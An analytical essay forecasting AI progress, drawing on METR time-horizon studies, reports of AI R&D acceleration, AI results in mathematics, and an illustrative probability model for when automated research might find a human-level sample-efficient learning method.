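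METR's time horizon trend seems solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although the task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Performance inside AI companies lags much further behind than that. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from public benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's measurements of their own staff's work. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If task lengths double every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about 18 months. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure is growing more slowly than the extrapolations, so the delay may be getting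 longer.

AI can speed up research well before it can do research alone. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those who used Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

METR also investigated research at Anthropic as a whole. It concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR thought AI probably caused most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would stop it. Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the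 evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

If sample efficiency keeps improving at the slow rate implied by better training recipes, closing a thousandfold gap would take about 66 years. Doubling the pace of AI progress would only cut that to 33. To close the gap sooner, automated research would have to much more than double the pace, or find a method that improves sample efficiency much faster than the trend.

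### Does success in mathematics carry over?

In mathematics, AI has already made discoveries faster than people. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with help from internal Claude models.

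*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined OpenAI's October release, which contained results on 372 of about 4,000 problems given to a model. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so most required more than a search for one. AI can evidently find long, original arguments that specialists had missed, and designing a learning method also involves a good deal of mathematics.

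But OpenAI could succeed on fewer than one problem in ten and still have hundreds of results to publish. A laboratory that wants a sample-efficient learner needs to solve one particular problem, which may be among those the AI fails to solve. Mathematicians had also stated their problems precisely, whereas researchers still disagree about how to measure sample efficiency.

The biggest difference is that formal proofs are easier to check than learning methods. A computer can verify a formal proof with almost no chance of error, so wrong attempts do little harm. Learning methods have to be tested in noisy experiments. Suppose a laboratory tests 4,000 new methods, one of which is a real breakthrough, and random variation makes 5% of the others look like one. The laboratory would then have about 200 false breakthroughs and one real one. AI researchers would produce even more false ones if they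 kept trying variations until one scored well.

The search wouldn't need a prohibitive amount of compute. At 3,000 GPU-hours each, 4,000 projects would take 12 million GPU-hours, which is five days on 100,000 chips. The laboratory could then repeat the 200 promising experiments on a larger scale. Noise makes the search slower and more compute-intensive than in mathematics, but the search could still succeed if the right method shows its advantage in a small experiment.

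Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind makes a more fundamental objection in the position paper *LLMs can't jump*. He argues that language models can find patterns in data and deduce consequences from axioms, but can't make the leap to a new axiom. When Einstein developed general relativity, Newton's theory fitted the observations so well that there was almost no error to learn from. Einstein reached his theory by imagining what a person in a falling lift would feel.

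Researchers who want a better learning method are in an easier position, because they have a large gap between machines and people to reduce. They may still need a conceptual leap, but they would at least be able to tell whether the new method was better.

### Splitting the forecast

A forecaster can handle all this by estimating the chance of a breakthrough separately for futures with and without automated research. If *a* is the chance that AI takes over most AI research early enough to matter, the overall probability is

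$$P = a\,p_{\text{auto}} + (1-a)\,p_{\text{human}},$$

where the two *p*'s are the chances of a breakthrough before the deadline in each kind of future.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The breakthrough is a method with human-level sample efficiency, and the deadline is the start of 2043. Human researchers have a 1.5% chance of finding it each year, one of the base rates from past breakthroughs, which comes to 21% over 16 years. In 60% of futures, AI takes over most AI research at the start of 2033. From then on, each year of searching is worth *s* years of human searching, so

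$$p_{\text{auto}} = 1 - 0.985^{\,6+10s}.$$

| How much automation speeds up the search (*s*) | Chance with automated research | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (1) | 21% | 21% |
| 3 times | 42% | 34% |
| 10 times | 80% | 57% |

It matters a lot how much AI speeds up the search for this method, as distinct from AI progress in general. AI might write code 50 times as fast as people but speed up the search only threefold, because larger experiments have to wait for chips and trials in real jobs take months.

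The example also assumes that the forecaster knows how hard the problem is. Suppose instead that the yearly chance of success is equally likely to be 5% or 0.5%. In the futures with automated research, a tenfold speed-up then gives a 70% chance of success. If the yearly chance were known to be 2.75%, the average of the two, the same speed-up would give 95%. The uncertainty lowers the result because faster research helps much less if the problem turns out to be very hard.

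The most important assumption is that AI can take over research without first learning as efficiently as people. If Forethought's reader is right that it can't, the method has to be found before research is automated, so AI researchers couldn't help find it. Human researchers would have only a 9% chance of finding it by 2033, so automated research couldn't arrive by then in as many as 60% of futures. The overall chance would stay at 21% however fast AI researchers would eventually be. A forecaster who expects a tenfold speed-up but gives the reader an even chance of being right should put the overall chance at 39%, the average of 57% and 21%.
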